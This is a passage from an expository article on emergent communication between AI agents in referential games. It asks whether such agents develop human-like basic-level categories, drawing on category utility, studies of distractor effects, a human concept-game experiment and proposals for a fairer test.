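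Corter and Gluck tested category utility on the properties that people had listed for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. It correctly gave all nine basic categories, such as apple and chair, higher scores than the categories above and below them. But the comparison with the level above was too easy. They had calculated how common each property of fruit was among fruit alone, so learning that something was a fruit added no information, and fruit scored zero.

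When they added an invented class of objects that shared no properties with the original one, the measure favoured only five of the nine basic categories. For fruit, it now favoured "fruit" itself. When the invented class shared two of fruit's properties, the measure favoured "apple" and "peach" again. The best level therefore depends on the other objects present, which in a referential game are the distractors.

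In the reconstruction game, if each feature is a 1 or a 0 and the loss is squared distance, the utilities of all the categories in a partition add up to the amount by which the partition lowers the loss. In the small world, the totals are 1.375 for the two groups, 3.125 for the four kinds and 3.625 for the eight items. Agents with enough signals to name every item would therefore do best by naming individual items, while agents with only four signals would do best by naming kinds. The four kinds have the highest average utility per category, but agents with enough signals for every item would prefer them only if each extra category carried a penalty.

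The idea behind category utility is still in use. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds a hierarchy by maximizing the information that categories carry about features. The program explained human performance in several classic experiments at least as well as older models. In those experiments, people sorted items into a few classes at one level, so the results are not evidence about the basic level.

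### How distractors set the level of detail

The small world also shows how distractors determine how specific signals have to be. Suppose that there is one distractor, which is never the target itself, and that the receiver has learned the code perfectly. The table gives the success rate for senders that name only the group, only the kind or the individual item:

| Where the distractor comes from | Group signals | Kind signals | Item signals |
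|---|---|---|---|
| The other group | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The other kind in the same group | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The same kind | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 79% | 93% | 100% |

A sender that distinguishes only furniture from fruit can't single out a chair when one of the distractors is a table. If the sender can't see the distractors, its messages have to be specific enough for the hardest rounds, even though most rounds may need less detail.

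The distractors set only a lower limit on detail, because item signals succeed in every round in the table. An experimenter who wants agents to use general names needs to discourage excess detail, for example by giving them a small vocabulary or by showing the sender and receiver different examples of the same category, as Mu and Goodman did in their concept game.

### Agents that choose how specific to be

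In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022), Ohmer and colleagues built a game in which the right level of detail changes from round to round. The sender receives an object as a list of attributes, such as red, dotted and circle, and a second list marking which ones matter in that round. The concept is "circle" if only shape matters and "red dotted circle" if all three attributes matter.

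The receiver sees a different object that matches the sender's on the relevant attributes, among distractors that may differ from it on one of them. The sender therefore has to mention every relevant attribute and has little reason to mention anything else. When the program drew distractors equally from all levels of the hierarchy, agents were more likely to add irrelevant details.

The agents in Ohmer and colleagues' model learned the game very well and could also describe many new concepts. They handled new combinations of attribute values better than cases where they had to ignore a value that had always been relevant in training. They sometimes left out irrelevant attributes and sometimes signalled that an attribute didn't matter, a bit like saying "a circle of any colour". But Ohmer and colleagues expressly leave basic-level effects out of the model, because they aim to study hierarchical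 reference in general rather than human-like naming.

In *Context Shapes Emergent Communication about Concepts at Different Levels of Abstraction* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2024), the sender must work out which attributes matter. The agents play a concept game with ten targets and ten distractors, all of them objects with three to five attributes. The distractors range from coarse, sharing none of the targets' defining attributes, to fine, sharing all but one. One type of sender sees both the targets and the distractors, while the other sees only the targets.

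Letting the sender see the distractors changed the language but didn't improve success on new concepts. Receivers classified 87% of the objects correctly when the sender saw the distractors and 89% when it did not, compared with 50% for guessing. Kobrock and colleagues also measured how closely messages and concepts matched one to one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With fine distractors, both types of sender scored 0.95. With coarse distractors, senders that couldn't see them still scored 0.95, but those that could scored 0.89 because they more often used one message for several concepts.

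The effect is small, but the payoff did not require it, since a fully specific message would have worked every time. The messages that Kobrock and colleagues print for one concept are equally long with coarse and fine distractors, so being less specific did not shorten them. They also cite an experiment by Hawkins and colleagues in which people used made-up words to communicate about objects in a hierarchy. Each word came to refer to one object when distractors were usually similar to the target, while words came to cover several objects when distractors were usually different.

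A follow-up, *Agents generalize to novel levels of abstraction by using adaptive linguistic strategies* (Kobrock, Ohmer and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents could communicate at a level of abstraction they had never practised. One set of agents trained on everything except the most specific concepts, the other on everything except the most general ones, and each set then had to describe the concepts left out of its training.

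| Unfamiliar level | Objects classified correctly | Share of messages that were new |
|---|---|---|
| Most specific | 82–96% | 34–56% |
| Most general | 63–84% | 0–26% |

The ranges cover averages for six data sets. Agents often described specific concepts by combining familiar symbols in new ways, as one might combine "blue" and "circle". This doesn't work for a concept with only one attribute. Agents that had never needed a message for "circle" alone mostly reused old messages, some of which may have meant something more specific, such as "blue circle".

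Kobrock and colleagues compare this to children who use a familiar word too broadly, such as "boot" for a sandal. Children also find superordinate categories harder than basic ones, but the children in Rosch's experiments hadn't been kept from practising at the superordinate level. The agents had no training at that level, so their difficulty with it isn't evidence that they would prefer the middle level if they practised at all of them.

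These games could hardly produce a basic level anyway, because the agents receive symbolic input in which any colour can go with any shape, so no properties tend to occur together. The most general concepts always have the highest category utility. With three attributes of four values each, it is 0.19 for concepts with one fixed attribute, 0.09 for two and 0.04 for three. Rosch and colleagues similarly note that the artificial stimuli in older psychology experiments lacked the correlations found in real objects.

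### People playing the same kind of game

The basic-level preference changes when people have to help a partner. In *Superordinate referring expressions in abstraction*, Kobrock, Uhlemann and Gotzner (2024) had 58 pairs of people play a version of the concept game online. The sender saw six pictures, two marked as targets, and completed the sentence "Select all images with ...". The receiver then had to click on the two targets.

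The pictures determined how general the sender's word had to be. If the targets were two dalmatians and another picture showed a different breed, "dog" was too general. If the targets were a dalmatian and a pug, "dog" was right. If they were a pug and a parrot, the sender needed "animal".

Senders nearly always adapted, choosing the appropriate level with an estimated probability of 90% when they needed a subordinate name, 97% for a basic name and 99% for a superordinate one. These estimates exclude rounds in which the receiver failed and answers that fitted none of the three levels, such as "chair and shelf". Receivers succeeded about 98% of the time when the name was at the appropriate level and 84% of the time otherwise.

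Senders still took about 20% less time to produce basic names than other names. Part of this difference came from word length, and when Kobrock and colleagues accounted for that, the difference fell to about 10% and was less certain. Receivers were no faster with basic names. Kobrock and colleagues suggest that basic names may be easier to retrieve from memory without the categories being easier to recognise. But they timed receivers only after both clicks, which could hide a small difference.

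Some research on rapid vision finds that people are faster at the superordinate level, identifying something as an animal sooner than as a bird. This conflicts with the result of Rosch's speed test, and the size and direction of the effect may depend on the task.

Students in Rosch's naming experiment wrote "chair" even when that didn't single out a picture, whereas senders in this game usually switched from the basic name when their partner needed a different one. A game whose distractors force a particular level can therefore show that agents adapt, but not which level they would otherwise prefer.

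### What agents with images have shown

The related evidence from agents that see images doesn't establish a basic-level advantage. Dessì and colleagues compared their agents' symbols with human labels and WordNet distances, but neither comparison tests whether the symbols fit "dog" better than "animal" or "Chihuahua". The purity score in the earlier game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni has the same limitation, since it used only one set of broad categories. Levy and colleagues did vary the level of the distractors, but their results don't show which level the agents' messages named.

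Longer messages could name several levels at once, with the first symbol marking a broad class and later ones narrowing it down. In the symbolic game of Lazaridou and colleagues, many messages for mammals began with the same symbols, which is a weak form of such a code. Lazaridou and colleagues also note that Havrylov and Titov's messages carried information about objects, but those agents used a pretrained encoder, so some of the categories may have come from its training. Even a perfectly hierarchical code would only show that agents can express several levels. To have a basic level, the agents would also need to learn one of the middle levels first or use it by default.

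### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of whether agents form human-like basic-level categories would use images whose properties tend to occur together and an encoder not trained on human labels. The sender would need enough signals to name individual things as well as broad classes. The test would also draw distractors from a realistic mix of scenes, since choosing them all from one category level would largely determine the result.

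The simplest measurement is how well the signals match human categories at each of the three levels, corrected for chance because the levels have different numbers of categories. An experimenter could also record which distinctions appear first in training, as with children's first words. The closest counterpart to Rosch's naming experiment would be to show the sender scenes in which a general, a middle and a specific signal would all succeed, and record which one it uses. Another test could teach new receivers the signals for each level. The receivers would have to choose among the same number of signals at every level, because otherwise the superordinate level would look easier just from having fewer categories.

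The most informative comparison would vary the structure of the world and check whether the agents' preferred level changes. In the eight-item world, giving each group one more feature is enough to make the group more useful than the kind. If agents switched levels at about the same point, that would be good evidence that they follow the same principle as category utility. Otherwise, the size of the vocabulary or the choice of distractors would more likely explain the level they use.

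Corter and Gluck describe an experiment by Murphy and Smith that used 16 drawings of invented tools in a three-level hierarchy. People were fastest to confirm that a drawing matched its middle-level name, as category utility predicted. Agents could play with the same drawings, allowing a comparison where neither agents nor people start with names for the objects.

Another check is whether expertise changes the preferred level. If a population often had to tell similar birds apart but rarely similar tools, its preferred level should become more specific for birds and stay the same for tools. The experimenter should also cluster the encoder's output before the agents play. If the middle level already stands out there, the agents may have got it from the images rather than from communication.
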